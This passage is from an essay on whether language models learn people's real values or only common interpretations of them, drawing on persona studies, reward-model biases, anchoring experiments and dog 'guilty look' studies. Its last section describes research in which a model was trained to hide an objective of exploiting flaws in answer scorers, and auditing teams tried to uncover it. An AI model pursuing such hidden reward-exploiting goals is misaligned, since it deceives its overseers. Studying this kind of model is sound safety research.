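Matthew Barnett made an influential case for the opposite view in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He was responding to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. In an old essay, Yudkowsky imagined someone wishing for their mother, who is trapped in a burning building, to be further away from it. A genie grants the wish by throwing her out. The person hadn't specified that she should survive unhurt, and people care about so many things of this kind that nobody could list them all. Barnett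 answered that GPT-4 could already distinguish good outcomes from bad ones fairly well when asked, so programmers could ask a later model about any outcome and use its answers as a description of human values.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligent AI to have trouble predicting what people would approve of, and that the hard part was getting it to care. Another critic pointed out that a very short program could also phone a random number and ask whoever answered what was good.

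That joke comes close to Barnett's own standard. Barnett credited GPT-4 with "fidelity approaching an average human", and explained in a footnote that fidelity meant matching the judgements of ordinary people. By that standard, judging well meant agreeing with people, who often misjudge one another. Even close relatives mispredict a patient's wishes about a third of the time. Barnett thought it unreasonable to demand more than such agreement, since Yudkowsky's essay was about the judgements "you would make".

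Barnett's standard seems good enough for the burning building case. People who say a rescued mother should be unhurt are reporting what they want for their own mothers, not interpreting a stranger. If nearly everyone reports the same wish, a model can reasonably predict that the next person will share it. The charge is stronger when that person is unlike most of the people who wrote the text, or is someone they tend to misread.

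In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) tested something close to Barnett's claim. They had four base models label moral claims as true or false, for example that it is polite to quit a job without notice. Without using human labels, the method searches for a logically consistent set of labels that the model can easily predict from one another. The resulting labels matched human labels at least 81% of the time on one collection of claims, and one model's labels matched 96% of the time on everyday moral questions from another collection.

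The "correct" answers, however, were the judgements of crowd workers. The second collection included only items that met thresholds such as agreement among four workers out of five, and ambiguous items were discarded. A model that shared a mistake with the workers would have scored a point for it. The result is good evidence that models pick up people's usual moral judgements from text, but it can't show whether those judgements are right. Liu and colleagues' comparison of candy rankings had the same limitation.

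### Group members, outsiders and models

One way to test whether models learn other people's interpretations is to have them speak as a member of some group and compare their answers with what members and outsiders write. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) did this in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, with 3,200 participants in the United States, 16 identities and four models from 2023, including GPT-4. Members of each group answered for themselves, outsiders imitated a member, and the models were instructed to speak from the perspective of, for example, a woman living in America. One question was what it is like to belong to the group in America today, and others were about political opinions on subjects such as immigration and health care.

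Wang and colleagues compared the free-prose answers using software that turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. For each of a model's 100 answers to a question, they found the closest answer from a group member and the closest imitation by an outsider, then tested which was closer on average. They also used five other measures, based on such things as shared wording and ratings on a five-point scale. Six measures and four models give 24 comparisons for the question about life in America, and 48 for each group's two political questions. The table shows in how many comparisons the models were significantly closer to the outsiders.

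| Identity | Life in America (of 24) | Political opinions (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |
| Member of Generation Z | No majority reported | 27 |
| Woman | No majority reported | 26 |

Wang and colleagues report no majority across the four models on either kind of question for the other eleven identities, which include Black people, Baby Boomers and people with attention deficit disorders. They also found no effect when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive or to rephrase something more positively. Answers to those tasks hardly varied with identity, so the models had few differences to get wrong.

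If a model's answers were equally close to both groups, a comparison would significantly favour the outsiders by chance only about one time in 40. Eighteen of the 24 comparisons did, which is far more than chance would predict, even though six measures of the same answers are not independent tests. But a significant difference can still be small, and in many cases the members' answers and the outsiders' imitations didn't differ significantly from each other. They differed more clearly for Black people and Black women, but the models showed no general tendency to resemble outsiders for those groups.

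The task may explain part of the resemblance, because the outsiders and the models were answering as someone else, while the members were answering as themselves. When asked to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, one model wrote that it "may not be able to visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border". A sighted person given the same task might write something similar without having read any of the same text.

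Wang and colleagues attribute the resemblance to the training text, which rarely records who wrote it. A model learns what tends to follow the words "a blind person" partly from writers who can see. This could also explain the result for White people, who seldom mention their own race, so others write much of the text about being White. Another experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers replaced a label such as "a Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre, the models' answers often moved closer to those of Black participants, though not for every model. The models were still playing a part, so the wording must have made some difference. The answers may also have moved closer because a name gives a model less to exaggerate.

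The models' answers were also less varied than people's for nearly every group. When describing life as a non-binary person, the models often mentioned the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored. One non-binary participant said it was "a bit complicated" and that they used both "he" and "they". This fits the premise that a model learns the usual interpretation, and suggests that less common ones get lost.

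Later studies have similar findings, but none repeats the whole comparison. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that five models described non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern people in less varied and more stereotyped terms than other groups. Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues, in *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, compared five openly available models with 193 people who rated 50 identity groups. The models rated groups such as Black, gay and transgender women more negatively than the people did, and groups such as White heterosexual men more positively. This difference reflects badly on the models, but it also casts doubt on the charge, which assumes that models share the interpretation of the people who might be asked to approve their ratings.

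### Testimony and corrections in the same text

The experiment with names suggests a reply to the charge. If a name can bring a model closer to what Black participants say about themselves, the model has probably learned something from Black writers as well as from writers who describe Black people. People write about what they want in diaries, memoirs and complaints. Other text records what they did, such as whether they took a job or sold a house. Some text also corrects earlier misreadings. For example, a woman who writes on a forum that her friend is avoiding her may report a week later that the friend was in hospital.

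*Normative assumptions* points out that people also lie, mislead and leave things out when they describe themselves. But their errors mostly differ from those of onlookers, so a model trained on both self-descriptions and onlookers' accounts could in principle use each to correct the other.

Some evidence suggests that models do better than outsiders. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who marked which of 27 emotions they believed each of their posts expressed. Five models and two sets of human readers then tried to identify the same emotions. One set of readers matched the author in age group, gender and race, and the other differed in at least two of these.

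| Who read the posts | Share of emotions named that the author had marked | Share of the author's emotions found | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 38% | 50% | 0.40 |
| Readers like the author | 38% | 29% | 0.32 |
| Readers unlike the author | 36% | 24% | 0.28 |

The models did better because they found more of the emotions the author had marked. When they named an emotion, they were no more likely to be right than similar readers were. They also tended to agree with one another more than the human readers did, although the author had not marked most of the emotions they named. So the models had not merely copied the errors of individual outsiders. They may still have learned the usual interpretation and applied it more consistently than a tired reader would, which could raise their scores even if they had learned nothing from first-person reports.

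Whether a model gives more weight to a correction than to the mistake it corrects is a separate question. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, studied a simple version of it by training small models on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that merely copied these frequencies would give the correct solution half of the probability. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiments gave it 59%, so it had a modest preference for the truth. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution got between 43% and 49%, depending on the model's size, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below half to the false solutions being slightly shorter. (In another experiment, with a false rule that spoiled only the first multiplication,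 the models did prefer the truth.)

Scattered misreadings of people may therefore partly cancel out in training, but "people who avoid eye contact want to be alone" is a consistent rule, and a model can learn a false rule as easily as a true one. The comparison is limited because these models were tiny and nothing else in their training text showed which rule was correct. A large model trained on autistic people's memoirs has more evidence about whether the eye contact rule is true.

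Six models from companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still showed signs of the old reading of autism several years after Jaswal and Akhtar's article. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) asked the models for advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to join colleagues for drinks after a tiring day. When the user mentioned being autistic, the models were on average about 2.4 times as likely to advise turning down an invitation. Claude 3.5 Haiku advised it 74% of the time, compared with 16% when the user didn't mention autism.

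This doesn't prove that the models assumed autistic users were uninterested in company. They may have assumed that a noisy bar would be exhausting, as it is for some autistic people. The users were also imaginary, so no one could ask what they wanted. Wohn and colleagues did interview 11 autistic adults, who disagreed about the advice. Some found it affirming, others infantilising, and one said it "reads like neurotypical advice for autistics".

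The correction is disputed. *Autistics appear different, but also are different, and this should be valued*, a published reply to Jaswal and Akhtar, agrees that unusual behaviour needn't mean low social motivation, but objects to the idea that autistic people's social interest is typical and argues that the differences should be valued. An AI told to take psychology as roughly true would have to choose among at least three accounts of the same people.

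### Love or freedom

The charge also assumes that training text contains one usual interpretation for a model to learn. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. A reward model scores answers by how much people would approve of them, and developers use the scores to train other models. They usually build a reward model by further training an existing language model on pairs of answers, each marked to show which one a rater preferred. Christian and colleagues examined ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama models and others on Google's Gemma models.

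Researchers asked reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score for every word in each model's vocabulary. Models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than models built on Gemma did, while the Gemma models ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", higher. The difference is one of degree, since the Llama models' ten highest-scoring words still included, on average, more about relationships than about achievement. An earlier study compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The top answer was a form of "Freedom" for the Llama version and a form of "Love" for the Gemma version.

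Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the pretrained models, before anyone had trained them on raters' preferences. Because the companies chose and filtered their training text separately, what the text says people value may depend on which text a company used. Other differences in how the companies built the models could also have contributed to the difference. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* gives an older example that is easier to connect with a particular culture. When researchers had a 2021 version of GPT-3 summarise texts from several countries, it recast Australia's firearm policy as a threat to liberty. Many Americans would accept that summary, but most Australians probably don't see their own law that way.

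A corpus seems to contain several agreements, and a model may learn a mixture that no community holds. That weakens the claim that raters will recognise their own interpretation in the model's answers, and the training experiments weaken it further. Christian and colleagues trained new reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical preference data, and the gap between the two narrowed as training went on. It never closed with 77,000 preference pairs but had largely gone with about 100,000. If the raters had shared all of a model's existing tendencies, training on their preferences would not have changed those tendencies.

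Training on the raters' judgments did not always remove the differences between reward models. After 100,000 pairs, reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese family of models, still differed from the others. Two other reward models, trained by a method that preserves more of the original model, still differed from each other after more than 630,000 pairs. Where the raters did change a model, they brought it closer to what they approve of, which may not be what other people value.

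### What a rater's approval adds

How much approval is worth depends on how many of the model's mistakes the rater would also make. Suppose that a model reads people correctly 80% of the time. A rater approves 90% of its correct readings, 90% of the mistaken ones that the rater shares, and only 20% of the other mistakes. If *s* is the share of the model's mistakes that the rater also makes, approval multiplies the odds that a reading is correct by

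$$\frac{0.9}{0.9s + 0.2(1-s)}$$

| Share of the model's mistakes that the rater also makes | Chance that an approved reading is correct |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| Half | 87% |
| All | 80% |

The last row, where the rater shares all of the model's mistakes, is the only one in which approval adds nothing. The charge is too strong as a claim about all approval, because raters do catch slips and eccentric readings. It is right about misreadings common enough to appear in the training text and to be shared by the raters. In those cases, approval does not make an answer more likely to be correct.

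Sometimes the person rating an interpretation is also the person being interpreted. If a man asks a chatbot to help with a letter to his brother and then says that it has understood what he wants, he is reporting on himself, though he can be wrong. A hired rater who judges advice to an imaginary autistic user is in a much weaker position, because the rater is guessing about someone else. A second language model would often be no better, since it may have learned from much the same text as the first. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers, finds that researchers are increasingly using models in place of human annotators, and that most of the papers don't define what they mean by values.

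Text about groups that outsiders often write about plausibly consists largely of other people's interpretations, but nobody has measured how far this holds for text in general. It is also plausible, but unmeasured, that hardly anyone has checked these interpretations. Models learn common interpretations along with other things, and raters share some of these interpretations but not all. The critic can therefore make a narrower charge, that raters' approval is weakest as evidence where a misreading is most widespread. Raters can't identify those cases by consulting their own opinions, so finding them requires an independent check.

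## Independent checks on a reading of someone's values

When a dog lowers its head and tail, freezes or slinks away, many owners conclude that it knows it has done something wrong. Alexandra Horowitz, a researcher at Barnard College, tested this reading of the guilty look on 14 dogs in *Disambiguating the "Guilty Look"* (2009). Each owner told the dog not to eat a treat and then left the room. In some trials, Horowitz gave the dog the treat while the owner was away. When the owners came back, she told them, sometimes falsely, whether the dog had obeyed, and they scolded it if they heard that it hadn't.

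Dogs that had eaten the treat looked no guiltier than dogs that hadn't. Dogs looked guiltier when their owners scolded them, and scolding had the most effect on those that had obeyed. At home, owners mostly scold dogs that have done something, so a person could live with a dog for years without finding out whether it looks guilty because of what it did or because it was scolded. Owners also help produce their own evidence when they scold the dog, see the look and take it as a confession.

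Some owners object that their dog looks guilty before they have found the mess, when they can't yet have scolded it. Julie Hecht, Ádám Miklósi and Márta Gácsi published a test of this claim in 2012, which Hecht describes in *Did He Greet Me Showing Guilty Behavior?* Owners enforced a rule that food on a table was for people, and then left their dogs alone with it. Some dogs ate the food and some didn't, but both groups greeted their owners in the same way, and owners could not tell from the greeting alone what their dog had done. The experiment also avoids a possible problem with Horowitz's study, that a dog which takes a treat from a researcher may not think it is disobeying, because Hecht's dogs took the food without being offered it.

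The experiments refute the claim that the look reveals a misdeed. They could do so because the researchers knew whether a dog had eaten the food without having to interpret its behavior, and Horowitz had decided it in advance. Neither experiment shows that dogs never feel guilty. An innocent child can feel guilty when a parent shouts, and perhaps an innocent dog can too, though according to an article in Scientific American, the dog may just be afraid or trying to avoid its owner's anger.

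Nobody can do this with most of what people want. A researcher cannot, for example, pick half of a group of widows at random and make them want to sell their houses. Experimental economists come closest, using a method that Vernon Smith set out in 1976. The experimenter gives someone a token and promises to buy it back for, say, $8, and so knows that the token is worth $8 to that person, however they bargain. The method assumes that people want money, which is usually safe, but it can't create a wish for company or for a flat by the sea.

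### A number that changes what people will pay

For most values, researchers need checks that are less direct. Anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on a later judgement, is a good case to try them on because nearly everyone who hears about it interprets it the same way. If the number changes what someone will pay, people call that a mistake. Armstrong pointed out that one could also imagine an agent for whom it is a preference.

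In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. The students first said whether they would buy each one for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then named the most they would pay, knowing they might really have to buy something. The fifth of the class with the highest digits offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet more than 95% of all the students valued the keyboard more than a trackball.

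Anchoring in general has held up well. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a review that combines 2,601 results, finds that high numbers raise people's answers by about 0.8 standard deviations compared with low ones. But the review covers many kinds of judgement, and the effect was smaller or absent when the number was random or when people had money at stake. Both conditions applied in the social security study. Numbers seem to move prices often, but a random number may not always do so.

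Part of the effect may be a reasonable inference. A student who hears "Would you pay $56?" may take it as a hint about what keyboards cost. In a 1999 study by Gretchen Chapman and Eric Johnson, about a third of participants said they had thought their social security digits were informative. Ariely and colleagues tried to rule out such inferences by having people price an unpleasant noise they had just heard, which has no shop price. People who first considered hearing it again for 10 cents then asked for an average of 40 cents, while those who first considered 50 cents asked for 60. The gap did not close over nine rounds. In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) reran this experiment and urged caution about striking first findings. In *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) replied that the new results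 were entirely consistent with the old ones.

There are at least two ways to describe someone whose price has moved toward a number she had been considering. The usual reading is that she dislikes the noise as much as before but made a planning error. Another is that she likes to name prices close to such a number, and she is choosing perfectly.

### Predicting what people will do next

Testing predictions can rule out some versions of the idea that people like to match numbers. In another experiment by Ariely and colleagues, 44 students priced three equally unpleasant sounds, considering a different amount before pricing each one. Half the students considered 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and the other half considered the same amounts in reverse. If people liked to match the latest number, those who had just considered 90 cents should have asked for more for the last sound. They asked for 45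 cents on average, against 63 cents from the students who had just considered 10, so the first number they considered seemed to matter most.

A determined defender can say that people like to match the first number they considered. This reading and the usual one both predict that the first number shifts every later price towards it, so testing more sounds could not tell them apart. Most of us would still reject the supposed taste because we think nobody wants to match a number, but that is one of the shared human judgements the check was supposed to test.

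Prediction is still useful because many mistaken readings imply predictions that can be checked. If Ruth's friends think she wants to stay in her house whatever her daughter does, they should expect her not to ring the estate agent when her daughter goes abroad.

### Asking, and telling people what happened

The quickest check on anchoring is to ask the students whether they care about matching their social security number. They would presumably say no. Their answer is evidence if people know what they want and say so honestly. Asking patients about treatment, or asking a man in a photograph how he felt, relies on the same assumption.

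However, people's accounts of themselves may have the same source as other people's accounts of them, as Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of the shoppers mentioned position, and when the researchers suggested that it had affected their choice, nearly all denied it. In other experiments, people's explanations of their own behaviour were much like those of outsiders who had only heard about the situation. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were often relying on common beliefs about why people do things. A student who says that the digits meant nothing to her may be reporting what she wants, or she may be applying the common belief that nobody cares about such digits.

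A stronger check is to tell people what influenced them and let them change their minds. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, did this for choices between lotteries. They asked people which rules they wanted their choices to follow. One standard rule is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. People then chose between lotteries, saw where their choices had broken rules they had endorsed, and could revise either. Many changed their choices to fit the rules, which suggests that they regarded the original choices as mistakes. Keeping a choice and giving up the rule would suggest the opposite.

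Someone has to explain a rule to people before they can endorse it, and the explanation may make the rule sound like the sensible thing to follow. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, also let people revise rules and choices that conflicted. In a later version of the paper (2026), they observe that both main ways of running such experiments involve some "education" or "preaching". The check assumes that people revise because they now see better what they want, but a participant who thinks that clever people are consistent may revise to look clever, and the instructions can convey the researcher's own idea of a good decision.

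Anchoring adds a further difficulty. Suppose a student who offered $50 for the keyboard learns that people with high digits offered an average of $56 and people with low digits $16. She lowers her offer to $30. She seems to agree that her first offer was a mistake, but $30 may be no closer to what she wants, because the two averages could also have influenced her. She may not have had a price in mind. Ariely and colleagues think people often begin with only a range of acceptable prices and settle on a figure when asked. If so, interpreters who agree that she doesn't value the digits are right, but they are wrong if they also suppose that the digits pushed her away from a true price.

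### Looking inside

One could try to find out what the number affects. If it changes only how people convert their dislike of the noise into dollars, that looks like an error in planning. If it makes the noise more unpleasant to them, they may be right to ask a higher price.

Numbers can change an experience. In a 2008 study by Hilke Plassmann and colleagues, 20 people tasted wine in a brain scanner. They rated the same wine as more pleasant when they thought it cost $90 a bottle rather than $10, and a region at the front of the brain was also more active. It would be odd to tell these people that their mistake about the price made them wrong to enjoy the wine.

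The scan is evidence that does not depend on what a taster chooses to say at that moment. But scientists treat activity in this region as a sign of pleasure largely because it tends to rise when people say they are enjoying something. They had to start with cases where everyone already accepted that someone was pleased. If people systematically misreported a certain kind of pleasure, a measure based on their reports could be wrong in the same way.

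Williams (2023), in *Affect, desire and interpretation*, argues that feelings help determine what people want. Williams imagines two men, Bob and Bob*, who make all the same choices. Bob dislikes nearly everything and always picks what he dislikes least, while Bob* enjoys nearly everything and picks what he likes best. Adding the same amount to the value of every option never changes which one ranks highest, so an interpreter cannot tell the men apart by their choices alone, but can by their pleasure and displeasure.

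Williams connects feelings to wants with a rule, which is roughly that if believing something gives you pleasure or displeasure of a certain strength, you ought to want that thing, for its own sake, to the same degree. Williams finds a similar rule plausible for what people are directly aware of, such as pain. The rule only requires that the feeling and the want match, so someone who enjoys other people's suffering should stop enjoying it rather than start wanting it. The correct reading of a person is then the one that makes him most rational overall, given his evidence, his actions and these feelings.

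To apply the rule to anchoring, we can compare how unpleasant two people find the noise. If it feels equally bad to both of them, but one asks for much more money because of her social security number, the number has probably changed her price but not her dislike. This assumes that we can compare feelings between people and that people's wants ought to match their feelings. The second assumption is a shared norm about what makes a person reasonable, and people often break it. Williams discusses a woman who devotes much of her life to campaigning against climate change but feels far angrier when someone pushes in front of her in a queue. An interpreter who looked only at the strength of her feelings would badly misjudge what matters to her. Williams replies that some of the difference is in how worked up she is rather than how bad she feels, and that the rest is a failure of rationality.

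An outside observer also has to work out which feelings are pleasant. Williams says that pleasant feelings encourage whatever produces them and unpleasant ones discourage it. An observer who relies on this already assumes that the target generally pursues what feels good, and therefore that the target's planner is not perverse.

### Fitting a value in with the rest

A reading can also be checked against the person's other values. de Font-Reaulx gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. She probably doesn't enjoy being vaccinated. She wants it because she wants to avoid flu, and someone who knows that could predict her choice without ever having seen her near a clinic. In general,

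$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

where V(o) is the total value of an outcome o to the person, r(o) is how much she values it for its own sake, and each impact is the difference she expects o to make to something else she values. Suppose that having flu is worth −100 to Miriam, not having it is worth 0, and she thinks vaccination lowers her chance of catching it from 30% to 10%. If she has no feelings about needles, the vaccination is worth

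$$(-100 \times 0.1) - (-100 \times 0.3) = 20$$

Someone might likewise value a keyboard because it makes typing comfortable or leaves more room on her desk. A match between its price and her social security number doesn't help her get anything else she is likely to want. This makes it seem implausible that she values the match, but doesn't rule it out, because a defender of that reading can include the match in r(o) as something she values for its own sake. The check therefore assumes that people have few isolated tastes of this kind, and we believe that too because of how we already interpret one another.

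The formula cannot rule out a complete reversal of someone's values either. If every r changes sign, so does every V. On the reversed reading, Miriam wants flu, the vaccination is worth −20 to her, and she goes to the clinic by mistake, but her values are just as coherent as before. De Font-Reaulx avoids this by assuming that people act in ways that tend to get them what they want. That assumption is reasonable, but it does not follow from the coherence of her values.

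Anchored prices can also pass a test of coherence. Someone who has agreed to pay $25 for an average wine will price a better one higher, because she remembers her first answer and keeps the second consistent with it. Ariely and colleagues likewise found that people asked for more money to listen to a noise when it lasted longer, whatever number they had started from. An observer who saw only these prices would see what looked like sensible preferences.

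A check for coherence is better at finding conflicts than at resolving them. For example, a smoker who values her health may believe that smoking is harmless. Correcting that belief might change what she wants, but de Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an assistant should serve her current desire or the one she would have if she knew more.

### Methods with different weaknesses

None of these checks is reliable alone, so there is reason to combine them. But agreement among several checks means little if they could all share the same source of error. Ariely and colleagues had groups of six to eight students bid for payment to listen to the noise. Some groups had first considered a price of 10 cents, and others a dollar. Over nine rounds, bids converged within each group, but the 10-cent groups and the dollar groups did not move closer to each other. The average payment was 8 cents in the 10-cent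 groups and 59 cents in the dollar groups. The members of each group were converging on a price influenced by the one the experimenter had given them all.

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking whether a method measures what it is meant to by measuring several traits, each with several unlike methods. Different methods' results for the same trait should agree, and more closely than one method's results for different traits. Suppose that people in an office rate how much each colleague wants company and how much each wants promotion. If the two ratings correlate at 0.7, but the ratings for wanting company correlate at only 0.3 with how often colleagues join others for lunch when they are free to, the raters may mostly be recording whom they like.

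Three of the experiments by Ariely and colleagues allow a rough comparison of this sort, because people responded to the same noise in different ways.

| Question | After a low number | After a high number |
|---|---|---|
| What is the least you would accept to hear the noise? (Number in dollars) | $3.55 | $5.76 |
| Would you choose the noise over a painful squeeze of the finger? (Number in cents) | 72% said yes | 64% said yes |
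| How long would you listen to avoid a sour drink? (Number in minutes) | 82 seconds | 162 seconds |

In the experiment with prices of $3.55 and $5.76, people also ranked the noise among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or finding the milk was off. People given higher numbers did not rank the noise as more annoying. So amounts of money changed prices, and lengths of time changed answers about time, but amounts of money had no clear effect on the ranking or on the choice between the noise and the squeeze. A number seems mainly to affect answers on its own scale. That is hard to explain if the number changes how much people mind the noise, and it supports the common view that anchoring does not change what people value.

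This evidence would be stronger if the experiments had been larger. Only 44 people chose between the noise and the squeeze. With two groups of 22, the difference between their percentages has a standard error of about 14 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a substantial effect.

Someone also has to decide whether a price, a ranking and a choice all measure the same dislike, and which to believe when they disagree. Here the ranking seems more trustworthy because we assume that a person's dislike of a noise depends more on how annoying it is than on her social security number. Campbell and Fiske's method can show that a measurement has gone wrong, but it can't supply that assumption.

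### Two kinds of independence

All these checks rely on some assumption about what people want or how they pursue it, so none of them is independent if independence means freedom from every normative assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that no check that uses behaviour, including what people say, can be independent in this sense, and a brain scan still needs someone to interpret it.

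A check can still be more or less independent of the interpreters' errors. If Ruth's friends all infer from seeing her prune the roses that she wants to stay in her house, asking another friend who saw the same thing hardly checks their reading. Ruth's own answer is better evidence, though she may share some of her friends' beliefs about what widows want. Her response to an offer on the house, once her daughter no longer needs it, could mislead for a different reason, since she might sell because she is short of money. All of this evidence depends on assumptions, but the friends' mistake about the roses is unlikely to have caused an error in all of it.

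The assumptions behind a check can also be much broader than the reading it tests. To learn from Ruth's answer, we have to assume that people usually mean what they say about where they want to live, but we don't have to assume anything about roses. Psychologists who thought that autistic people avoid eye contact because they prefer to be alone could have asked autistic people about this. That check would have relied only on the general assumption that people can often say whether they want company. The psychologists might have given up their explanation while keeping that assumption.

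The assumption that people mostly aim at what they want is hard to test, because almost any test would rely on it. But every interpreter in the dispute about Ruth accepts it, and so does Ruth. The checks can therefore settle disagreements among people who share the assumption, though they would not persuade someone who believed that everybody wants the opposite of what they pursue.

### Testing a model's readings

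When the target is a machine, researchers can come close to setting its aims, as Horowitz controlled what the dogs had eaten. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the systems that score models' answers. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine its inner workings and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only exchange messages with it, did not. The researchers could judge the teams' answers because they had chosen the objective, but they first had to check that the training had worked. They did this by watching how the model behaved in new situations.

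An AI interpreter could take the same kind of test. Passing would not show that it reads people well, because people may pursue their aims quite differently from a model trained for an experiment. To test it on people, researchers could use Smith's tokens. They would secretly promise to buy the token from each participant at a different price, let the participants bargain by text message, and ask the AI how much each of them valued the token. This would test whether the AI can separate what people want from how cleverly they bargain, at least when they want money.

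Most values need a test with real people who can say what they want. Wohn and colleagues found in 2026 that models were more likely to advise turning down an invitation when the user mentioned being autistic, but the users were imaginary. Researchers could instead recruit autistic and non-autistic people, including some in each group who wanted to go for drinks with colleagues and some who didn't. They would give the model each person's description of the evening with and without a statement that the writer was autistic, regardless of whether that was true. This would separate the effect of the label from the effect of the person's wish, as Horowitz separated the effect of scolding from that of disobedience. If the model's reading followed the label more than the wish, that would suggest it was relying on a stereotype.

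Li and colleagues (2025) already compared models' answers with those of the people who wrote the social media posts, though about emotions rather than values. A further step would be to report separately the cases in which human raters all agree but the person they are interpreting disagrees with them. Suppose there are 1,000 unanimous cases, and the person disagrees with the raters in 50 of them. A model that always copied the raters would match the person's own answer in 95% of the 1,000 cases but in none of those 50.

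Some of the 50 disagreements would be slips by the targets. If people misreport what they want 2% of the time at random, and the raters are usually right, slips alone would produce about 20 disagreements. Asking everyone again a month later would remove nearly all of these, because the chance of making the same random slip twice is 0.04%. It would not remove a settled mistake that someone makes about herself. To detect one, the researchers would need to see what she chose when she had the chance, and perhaps tell her what the raters thought and ask whether she still disagreed.
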